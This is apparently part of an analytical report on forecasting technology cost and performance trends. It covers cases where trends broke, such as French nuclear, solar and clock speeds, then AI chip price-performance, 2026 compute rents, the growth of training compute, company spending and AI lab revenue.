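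If half of the original fall in cost came from each source, the forecast would lie between the two trend laws' forecasts whenever production speeds up. In the earlier example, where the growth rate of production doubles, the experience curve predicts that cost falls 19% a year and the exponential trend predicts 10%. An even split would give a fall of about 15% a year.

### Trends that broke

French nuclear power is the best-known case of costs rising with experience, which Grubler (2010) called "negative learning" in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*. Conditions looked ideal for reducing costs, with central decisions, stable regulation and a high degree of standardisation. Yet Grubler estimated that the cost per kilowatt rose about 3.5-fold between reactors from 1974 and those built after 1990.

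French nuclear construction costs did rise, but probably more slowly than Grubler estimated. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used construction costs that France's national audit office had released that year. Costs rose 3.76% a year in these figures and 8.97% a year in Grubler's, rates at which they would double in 19 years and 8 years respectively. The paper found that costs fell with experience of building the same type of reactor, but not with France's total experience of building reactors. France built six types in three sizes, so it repeatedly moved on from designs it had learned to build. The evidence for this learning effect is fairly thin. There were only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, experience and building time all rose together, so an ordinary regression could not separate their effects. The result depends on a technique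 that combines correlated variables.

The solar trend paused for a different reason, a shortage of purified silicon from 2005 to 2008. Solar manufacturers had long used silicon wafers that chip makers rejected, but around 2006 their demand for purified silicon overtook the chip industry's. Module prices stopped falling for several years. If a price that normally falls 10% a year stays flat for four years, it ends up about 50% above its trend.

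Silicon producers then expanded rapidly. By 2012 a module cost $1.08 a watt, compared with about $1.46 if costs had kept falling after 2001 at their 1980–2001 rate. A random walk with drift describes this episode poorly because it assumes that a bad year is never made up. The silicon shortage was a temporary shock that new factories could end, although the larger solar factories of those years also helped costs catch up.

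Chip clock speeds, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, hit a more lasting limit. Intel's 486 processor ran at 25 megahertz in 1989, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, a rise of about 40% a year. At that rate, chips would have passed 100 gigahertz by 2014, but desktop processors that year ran at about 4. Engineers had kept heat under control by lowering the voltage as they shrank transistors. Transistors leak too much current at very low voltages, so engineers could not keep lowering the voltage, and faster clocks would have overheated the chips. The number of transistors on a chip continued to grow, and manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processors on each chip.

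DNA sequencing broke its trend by improving faster. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and $7 million in October 2007, a fall of roughly 35% a year. A year later it was about $340,000. Sequencing centres had switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel, and this one change cut the cost about 21-fold.

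### How often do trends jump?

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden leaps in the history of technology. The researchers measured each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

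*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and fifteen had one equal to a hundred or more. Because many of the records were sparse or noisy, the researchers also judged whether each jump was clearly outside the earlier trend. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both clear and larger than a hundred years. The paper traces these jumps to ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

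AI Impacts calls its figures, including the 32%, a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, because it began with inventions that people suspected of causing leaps and then looked for measures that might show them. The measured size of a jump also depends on which earlier trend the researchers compare it with. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was already accelerating.

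A ten-year threshold also misses breaks that matter in fast-moving fields. The fall in DNA sequencing costs in 2007–08 equaled about seven years of progress at the previous rate, so it came only six years early and would not count. The survey also covers only leaps forward, so it excludes cases like clock speeds and French reactors.

The rate of progress changed suddenly in 15 of the 38 trends Grace studied, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. So it may be a mistake to expect the old slope to return after a jump. A superconductor discovered in 1987 put the highest temperature at which any material superconducts 140 years ahead of its trend, and the rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes in rate a quick observation that still needs checking.

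### Conditions for a usable trend

A trend is easier to extend when its unit of measurement stays the same. A watt of solar capacity was much the same product in 1980 and 2012, but a megawatt of French nuclear capacity came from a succession of designs with different safety features. In the AI Impacts survey, trends also jumped more often when they measured a single product feature, such as the size of a ship. The 16 measures of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Someone can build an enormous ship without improving shipping, but it is harder to make a sudden large gain on a measure that captures most of what buyers want.

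Progress is also steadier when it comes from many small improvements that do not depend on one another. Thresholds make it less steady. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Someone who tracked aircraft speed and range separately could have predicted the jump.

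A long record narrows the range of error in a forecast and can also show whether the curve changes shape. In a survey by AI Impacts, trends consistently classed as linear or as exponential were about half as likely to have a jump as those that switched between the two. The survey found no jump in image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network, won a major contest in 2012, but it had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

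A trend stays steady only if whatever drives it, such as production, research budgets or sales, also stays steady, and a smooth past does not guarantee this. Wartime orders for weapons grew rapidly and then collapsed within a few years. An exponential trend fitted to the growth years would have forecast that weapon costs would keep falling at the same pace, although about half of the decline came from production that was about to stop.

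Ceilings and scarce inputs are hard to see on a chart. Yield in solar factories reached 95% in 2012, so further gains could barely lower costs, although the overall cost curve was still falling. A fast-growing industry also eventually outgrows supplies that used to be plentiful. Chip makers used more than 80% of the world's purified silicon before 2000, but solar manufacturers used about 90% of it by 2012. For fifteen years, clock speeds met most of the other conditions for a predictable trend, with a fixed unit, a long record and steady investment. A forecaster would have needed to know about voltage and heat to foresee the end of that trend.

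## Does computing power for AI get cheaper on schedule?

Clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, but buyers of the chips that train and run AI models have kept getting more computing performance per dollar. Epoch AI measured this for 24 kinds of AI chip from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, it divided the total computing performance of the chips sold by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. It expressed performance in bit-operations per second, the number of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as much as two on 8-bit numbers.

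A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. A fitted exponential trend gives growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Farmer and Lafond's method, which uses only the first and last values, gives about 40% a year for the same data. The fitted trend is steeper because most of the gain came in a burst in the middle of the period.

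Moore's two-year doubling amounts to 41% a year, which lies inside Epoch's interval, so three years of data cannot show that AI chips improve faster than Moore's law. Moore's law also describes the number of transistors on a chip rather than what a dollar buys. The price of a transistor is a closer comparison, and in Farmer and Lafond's data a dollar bought about 65% more transistors each year. AI chips have improved more slowly than that, but far faster than ordinary processors have lately. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* recounts a 2018 lecture in which the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson said that the speed at which a processor runs a single sequence of instructions had grown 52% a year in the 1980s but was growing only 3% a year by 2018.

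A longer comparison gives some support to the 49% figure. Nvidia, which receives most of the world's spending on AI chips, launched its P100 in 2016 and was selling the GB300 in 2025. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and does roughly 200 times as much calculation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much, which is also a gain of 49% a year over nine years. Two chips are too few to establish a trend and the exact match is luck, but the three-year rate is not out of line with the nine-year one.

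Within those three years, though, the trend predicted single years poorly. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when buyers spent most of their money on one chip, Nvidia's H100. It then began roughly doubling each year as they moved to the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the GB300. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for 79% of spending in Epoch's table and performance per dollar rose less than 3% from the previous quarter, so the rapid growth seems to have been nearly over.

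### Where the gains come from

Manufacturers can still fit more transistors on a chip, and AI gives designers an easy way to use them. Training or running a language model is mostly matrix multiplication, which means multiplying and adding numbers from large tables. A chip can do many of those steps at once, so designers can use the extra transistors for more copies of the same small circuit.

Designers gain more by specializing chips for matrix multiplication. A general-purpose processor devotes much of its area to circuitry that selects which instructions to run next, which a specialized chip hardly needs. Hennessy and Patterson give the example of Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which ran neural networks 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor and with 80 times the energy efficiency.

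Language models still work well when their numbers are rounded, so engineers can also speed up computation by storing those numbers in 16 or 8 bits, where scientific software would use 32 or 64. The circuits for shorter numbers are smaller and faster. ALLPCB, a circuit-board supplier, roughly estimates that 16-bit arithmetic on specialised circuits runs about ten times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic.

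Progress from using shorter numbers is limited. Epoch AI understands that major laboratories now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference, and three more halvings would reduce those to a single bit. Epoch's 49% figure depends less on shorter numbers than a plain count of operations would, because it measures bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Halving the length therefore raises the measure only if it more than doubles the speed.

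Some differences in performance per dollar between chips have little to do with engineering. In Epoch's table, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. Epoch prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia, including a large profit margin. If spending moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's, the average would improve even if the chips themselves stayed the same. American export restrictions also affect the average. Nvidia designed the H20 for China under those restrictions, and it offers less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar. In early 2025 about a tenth of total spending went to the H20, which lowered the quarter's average by about 9%.

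### Purchase price, rent and the owner's cost

Epoch's trend concerns the purchase price of a chip per unit of performance. People often use "the price of compute" to mean the hourly rent for one chip. The cost to a company that owns a data centre differs from both.

Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000. Spread over five years of continuous use, or 43,800 hours, that is about 68 cents an hour. Rent also has to cover the rest of the server, the building, electricity, interest, hours when nobody rents the chip, and profit. Epoch's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership.

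Because servers make up only 60% of the owner's costs, a drop in chip prices lowers those costs by a smaller percentage. Performance per dollar grows 49% a year, so each unit of performance costs a third less than it did a year earlier. If servers became cheaper at that rate and nothing else changed, the owner's cost per unit of computing would fall only about 20%. More energy-efficient chips would reduce the other costs too.

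The owner also pays most of the money before renting out any chips. The gigawatt data centre would cost $38 billion up front and another $4.5 billion to run for five years. Once it exists, the owner is better off renting out chips at a low price than switching them off, and in a shortage can charge far more than they cost. Rents can therefore rise or fall a lot while costs stay the same.

### Rents and memory in 2025 and 2026

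The price of renting compute rose sharply in 2026. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute had historically fallen about 30% a year but had just risen 30% in four months, its first sharp increase. He said continued rises would be one sign of an acceleration in AI, but thought this one might be temporary.

Rents kept rising. In June, *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (中财网, 2026) reported analysts' figures that a one-year lease on an H100 had gone from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, and the rent of a B200, a Blackwell chip, from $2.63 to $5.10. Chips for hire without a long contract had sold out. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the H100's rent on the trading platform Ornn had risen 22% in the month to 7 September. Nebius, a cloud company, then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October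 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Two EconoTimes articles give later readings, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Chip | Dollars per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | H100 | about 2 | rough market rate | Todd |
| June | H100 | 2.35 | one-year lease | 中财网 |
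| June | B200 | 5.10 | hourly rent | 中财网 |
| 7 September | H100 | 3.28 | Ornn platform | 정 |
| 7 September | B200 | 6.75 | Ornn platform | 정 |
| Mid-October | H100 | 2.74 | index of transactions | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October | H100 | 3.53 | median advertised rate | EconoTimes |
| 28 November | B200 | 9.52 | implied price | EconoTimes |

These rows come from different price series, so they do not form one curve. In the same week of October, the median advertised rent for an H100 was 29% above the transaction index, a gap about as large as the rise that worried Todd. Increases within a single series are better evidence: 38% for the one-year lease, 22% in a month on Ornn, and the increases in Nebius's own price list. Rents also fluctuated within a series. In the 30 days before 7 September, the H100's rent on Ornn moved between the mid-$2 range and above $3.

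The rent for H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, rose in 2026 because companies that could not get enough of the newest chips competed for H100s instead. This was unusual, since old chips normally lose value when better ones arrive. In 2025 the investor Michael Burry had argued that large technology companies were inflating their profits by assuming that AI chips would stay useful for too long.

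Demand explains much of this. In June Bogaart and colleagues reported an estimate by Epoch researchers that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Supply responds slowly. Buyers of 1,000 chips faced a wait of 12 to 15 months in June, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). New chips can offer more computing power per dollar throughout such a shortage, because the number of chips reaching data centres limits supply. Epoch's price-performance series would not have shown the shortage even if the series had continued into 2026, since it gives nearly every chip a single purchase price for all quarters.

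Costs rose as well. The analysts behind the June figures said that cloud companies had raised prices by up to 34% during the year because their supplies had become more expensive. Part of the reason is probably the high-bandwidth memory packaged with AI chips, which feeds them data quickly. Epoch estimates that this memory grew from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in its May 2026 analysis, so spending on memory rose about 57% relative to spending on all the other parts. The share alone does not show how much of the increase came from higher memory prices and how much from chips that carry more memory.

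Todd also gives a reason why rents could go far higher. If an AI could do everything a remote office worker does, employers would pay up to the value of that work for the chips to run it. He puts American office wages at about $50 an hour and estimates that an H100 can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The rent, at $2 an hour, could therefore rise a great deal. The argument holds only if AI can really replace the worker and chips remain scarce after companies have had years to build more. Still, when chips are scarce, their rent depends on what the best-paying customer can earn with them, so it need not follow their cost.

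### How the unit changes the trend

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks the theoretical peak speed of chips in 32-bit arithmetic, though modern training mostly uses shorter numbers. Epoch estimates total computing capacity in H100 equivalents, based on 8-bit operations. Google's newer TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100s. These measures all count arithmetic, but some work is limited by something other than arithmetic speed.

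AI agents are the clearest case of a chip with fast arithmetic spending part of its time waiting because it has too little memory. An agent is a model that carries out a long task in many steps, and each step needs nearly all the text from the steps before. To avoid processing that text again, the system saves intermediate results, which can fill a chip's memory. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, servers then have to move the overflow to slower memory, pass saved results between machines quickly, and send each conversation to a machine that already holds its history.

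Memory has improved more slowly than computing performance. According to ALLPCB, the computing performance of AI hardware doubles about every 2.3 years, while the capacity and speed of its memory each double about every 4 years. At those rates, computing performance grows about 20-fold in a decade and memory less than sixfold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By this index, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026). A likely reason is that recent systems relieved a bottleneck in memory or communication. This lets chips use arithmetic capacity that previously sat idle,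 so output can grow faster than arithmetic capacity does.

Both figures describe chips that cost the same, so capacity for agents per dollar grew about 1.8 times as much as plain computing capacity per dollar that year. Someone planning to run agents would have underestimated the year's progress by using operations per second. The new index can't yet replace the old measure as a basis for forecasts, because one year's change is weak evidence about the next, and a lead gained by removing a bottleneck may shrink once the bottleneck is gone.

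### How far ahead the trend can be trusted

Price-performance meets some of the conditions for a usable trend. A bit-operation is a fixed unit, and the comparison with the P100 shows a similar rate over nine years. But Nvidia's chips accounted for about 80% of the spending in the last quarter of Epoch's data, so the average depends heavily on when Nvidia releases a new generation and on its profit margin.

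Epoch's quarterly figures allow a small test of how simple forecasts would have done. A forecaster in early 2023 who assumed only that performance per dollar doubles every two years would have been about 49% too high for the third quarter of 2024 but within about 2% for the end of 2025. Extrapolating the previous eighteen months of growth from mid-2024 would have done much worse, underestimating the end-of-2025 figure by a factor of about 2.2. Over the nine years from the P100 to the GB300, doubling every two years predicts a 23-fold gain, but the actual gain was 37-fold.

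The error formula from the earlier technologies gives a range for future progress. Farmer and Lafond's line relating the speed of improvement to volatility suggests a volatility of about 0.32 for a technology improving 49% a year. With nine years of history and their correction for correlated shocks, performance per dollar should be 1.1 to 2.1 times today's level after one year in about two cases out of three. After three years the central forecast is 3.3 times today's level, with a range of 1.5 to 7.4. A buyer can expect a better deal in three years, but how much better is uncertain.

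Rents are much harder to forecast. If the H100's rent had kept falling 30% a year from Todd's $2 in May, it would have been about $1.72 in mid-October. The transaction index stood at $2.74, so after only five months the forecast was off by about sixteen months of decline at that rate. Solar prices returned to their old trend after the silicon shortage. Rents may do the same when enough chips, memory and data centres arrive, but that depends on demand growing more slowly than supply, and past rents are not enough to predict whether it will.

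## Can training compute and spending be extrapolated?

Most of the growth in AI training compute comes from developers spending more, and only a small part comes from cheaper chips.

The best-known trend line for training compute failed. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covers fifteen prominent models, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs that Google's DeepMind built in 2017. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. Where a paper gave enough detail, the researchers counted the operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and by the speed the chips probably reached. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with 300,000-fold growth.

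They thought it would be a mistake to feel sure that the trend would stop soon. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, went further and told a US congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years.

By 2020 the trend line was already too high. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) reports that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that year took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, each about 10^20 operations, while the line had predicted 20,000. At a doubling every 3.4 months, that gap is only eight months of growth, and Lohn and Musser still described the trend as more or less intact. But extending the same line to July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, gives about 4 × 10^29 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, took about 5 × 10^26. The line was too high by a factor of nearly 900, which is about four years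 of growth at the pace of the 2020s.

### Why the 3.4-month line failed

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Before deep learning (the use of large, many-layered neural networks), training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months, roughly in step with Moore's law. Afterwards it doubled every 4 to 9 months, with a central estimate of 5.7 months for 2012 to early 2022. That is about fourfold growth a year. OpenAI's rate implies more than elevenfold, though not because OpenAI miscounted.

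When the same researchers fitted only the years that OpenAI had studied, using 31 models, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. The range was 2.8 to 6.2 months, which means growth of between 4-fold and 20-fold a year. OpenAI gave no range, but its estimate used only 15 models and could not have been more precise.

The researchers offered two explanations for the later slowdown. Either a single trend slowed after 2017, or a group of very expensive models split off in late 2015 and then grew more slowly, doubling about every nine months. They favoured the second explanation because the large models seemed to reflect a drastic change in funding. If they are right, OpenAI's trend line connected ordinary models to the first of the expensive ones, so the jump between the two groups looked like fast growth within one.

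Budgets also started very low. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 had cost less than $10 million. It attributed most of the growth in training compute to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most researchers trained on one to eight graphics chips. A laboratory can move from eight chips to hundreds at modest cost, but increasing compute by the same factor again costs far more.

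Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long spending could keep up with the growth in compute. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and calculated that continuing the trend would multiply the cost of the largest experiment by ten every 1.1 to 1.4 years. That cost would reach $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year, within 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, within five to six. Lohn and Musser extrapolated the trend to June 2026, when a single training run would cost more than the entire US GDP. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, this would happen only eleven months later.

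Both calculations gave a latest date by which rising costs had to end the trend, but it ended years earlier. Carey thought AlphaGo Zero's final training run had cost around $3 million, and Lohn and Musser considered $4.6 million a likely figure for GPT-3. Spending on record runs had barely grown between the two.

### The rates since 2020

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. Over four years, compute would grow 256-fold at the low end of that interval, 625-fold at the central estimate and 1,296-fold at the high end, so a small uncertainty in the yearly rate becomes a large one in the total. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year. Together these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, which is consistent with the 5-fold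 estimate.

The growth rate is less certain for the past eighteen months than before, because developers of closed models seldom disclose their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the data after early 2025 as limited. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the largest training runs of 2026 fit the earlier trend.

Machines and buildings are easier to count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Its dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI has since tracked individual sites, chip sales and companies' spending.

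| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months | Epoch AI |
| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5-fold | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months | Epoch AI |
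| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 10 months | Epoch AI |
| Hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers | 1.9-fold | 13 months | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |

Training runs have grown about twice as fast as the supply of chips, so they use a growing share of it. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, estimated that one frontier run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it lasted. If that share doubles every year, it will reach 100% in a little over five years. The 5-fold trend will therefore have to slow by about 2030 unless chip production grows much faster or runs last much longer.

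Chip sales have not grown at a steady rate either. The computing capacity sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, before growth slowed to its present rate. There are signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

### Why spending looks smooth

On a logarithmic axis, training compute and spending look like the experience curves of solar modules or transistors, but their growth depends on investment decisions. No company could have produced the fall in solar module prices just by deciding to, whereas about half a dozen companies account for much of the spending on compute, and none of them has to keep increasing it.

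The curve is smooth because building takes time. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated the delay at each scale of investment. A laboratory can rent chips worth less than $30 million almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year. A data centre takes one to two years, a very large one two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Money that a board approves in one year becomes working machines over the next several, so a sudden change in plans affects the curve gradually.

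Because of the same delay, building plans give a partial view of data centre capacity a year ahead. Meta, for instance, expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. The largest data centre today, xAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by January 2028, so the trend will have slowed unless another site overtakes Hyperion.

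Forecasts of total spending have done well over short periods. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found that capital expenditure at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own most of the large cloud data centres, had grown 70% a year since early 2023. In February 2026 Epoch projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and Bogaart and colleagues reported that the actual figure was $156.1 billion. A forecast that repeated the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have been 10% too low. Epoch's forecast was an easy one, though, because the quarter was already half over. The same trend gives $770 billion for all of 2026, more than the companies' own statements implied at the start of the year. In April Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's total at nearly $700 billion.

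A single company's compute is harder to forecast than the total, because one contract can change it. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. The deal moved capacity equivalent to about 300,000 H100s from xAI to Anthropic without adding to the world total.

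In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At 4-fold a year, spending doubles every six months, but Anthropic's more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. It reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter and expected to spend $6 billion in the second. Chip rents rose sharply in 2026, so part of the increase came from higher prices rather than more compute.

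### What has to bend the curve

Growth of 4-fold a year is 256-fold in four years. Anthropic now spends at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, so 4-fold growth would take it to about $10 trillion by late 2030, nearly a tenth of the world's present output. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, and tripling that every year for four years gives $4 trillion. Both trends will slow unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster. It is much less clear which limit will slow them first.

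The leading developers still have some room to grow faster than the supply of chips. In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch's Josh You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers used less than half. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other software. In Josh You's illustration, the two companies start at 20%, and their compute grows 4-fold a year while the world's grows 3-fold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If world capacity grows only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have lately, their share reaches 80% in about three years. After that, their compute can grow no faster than the chip industry does.

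Electricity is a tighter constraint on individual companies than on the world. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach 51 gigawatts at the end of 2028 and 154 at the end of 2029. The consultancy McKinsey projects that worldwide demand for AI data centres could reach 156 gigawatts in 2030, so OpenAI alone would need nearly all of it. OpenAI expects slower growth. Its internal forecast is for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which means growth of 2.5-fold a year if the number is 12. *AI in 2030* expects AI to use between 1% and a little over 2% of the world's electricity by 2030, which is no obstacle in itself, but developers lack sites that already have a large grid connection and permits.

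Investors have so far been willing to pay for growth in compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Campbell Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding the programme. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, will cover much of the loss on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Five data-centre projects borrowed another $15.2 billion, with similar support from Google. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports, but asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without its support. The analysis concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

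The case is good evidence for the next year or two and weaker evidence beyond that. Lenders relied solely on Anthropic's promise and the value of the chips for only $4.5 billion of the chip debt. Broadcom's largest possible loss is reportedly $29 billion on a little over one gigawatt, and the partners describe the deal as the start of a programme of more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. On the same terms, Broadcom's guarantees would approach $600 billion. The technology news site The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies, wrote that capital was emerging as the main bottleneck. Smaller cloud companies have to borrow without the backing of a company like Google, so they would probably run short of capital first.

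Even the largest companies are getting close to the limit of what they can fund from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that five big cloud companies were on course, by the third quarter, to spend more cash on capital projects than their businesses bring in. According to S&P Global (2026), analysts expect these five to account for 52% of capital expenditure by S&P 500 companies in 2028, up from 13% in 2020.

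The last limit is the size of the economy. Capital expenditure on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, 4-fold annual growth in their compute will require 4-fold annual growth in the world's compute. With chip performance per dollar improving 49% a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of today's US GDP.

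Epoch AI's forecasts of when growth will slow have differed. *AI in 2030* projected that growth could continue on all the main trends to 2030, when the largest models would take 1,000 times the compute of those of 2025, on clusters of chips costing about $200 billion. That is growth of 4-fold a year, the low end of the interval for the current trend. The article on lead times, also from 2025, projected that laboratories' total compute would soon grow more slowly. It assumed initial growth of 2.2-fold a year and estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay, which would put off a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The two forecasts are partly compatible, because a developer can keep enlarging its biggest training run for a while by giving it a larger share of a slowly growing total. But the slowdown had not arrived by late 2026, when OpenAI's spending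 was growing 3-fold a year. Longer lead times may still slow growth once companies need new chip factories.

### Revenue

The lenders and boards behind this spending are counting on sales, which have grown faster than almost anyone expected. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Yearly growth rose from about 3-fold to nearly 5-fold and then to 7.5-fold, whereas companies' growth usually slows as they get bigger.

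Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI*, published in February 2026, extrapolated annual revenue growth of 10-fold for Anthropic and 3.4-fold for OpenAI, and projected that Anthropic would move ahead by the middle of the year. Epoch called this an aggressive way to forecast, noted that Anthropic's growth had already slowed to about 7-fold, and cited reports that both companies expected to slow down. Anthropic did move ahead, but its revenue grew much faster than the forecast assumed. By the end of July its annualised revenue was reportedly $65 billion and OpenAI's a little over $40 billion, although Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share. Growing 10-fold a year from $9 billion at the start of the year would have brought Anthropic to only about $34 billion by then, roughly half the reported figure.

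Revenue growth may already have slowed within 2026. The two companies' combined revenue was reportedly around $55 billion at the end of March, nearly double its level at the start of the year, but then took about four months to double again. At the first quarter's growth rate, it would have reached about $123 billion in those four months, compared with the reported $105 billion. Both rates are exponential, but over a full year the first would multiply revenue about 11-fold, while doubling every four months would multiply it 8-fold. You and Bye warn that the dates and figures behind these calculations are too uncertain to take literally.

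They offer two explanations for the acceleration since 2025. Coding agents may have become useful enough in late 2025 to set off a single burst of adoption, as ChatGPT did in 2022. Or each improvement in the models may open a new market, in which case growth could last much longer. That growth would still have a limit, because even if AI revenue only tripled each year, it would be as large as today's world economy in six years.

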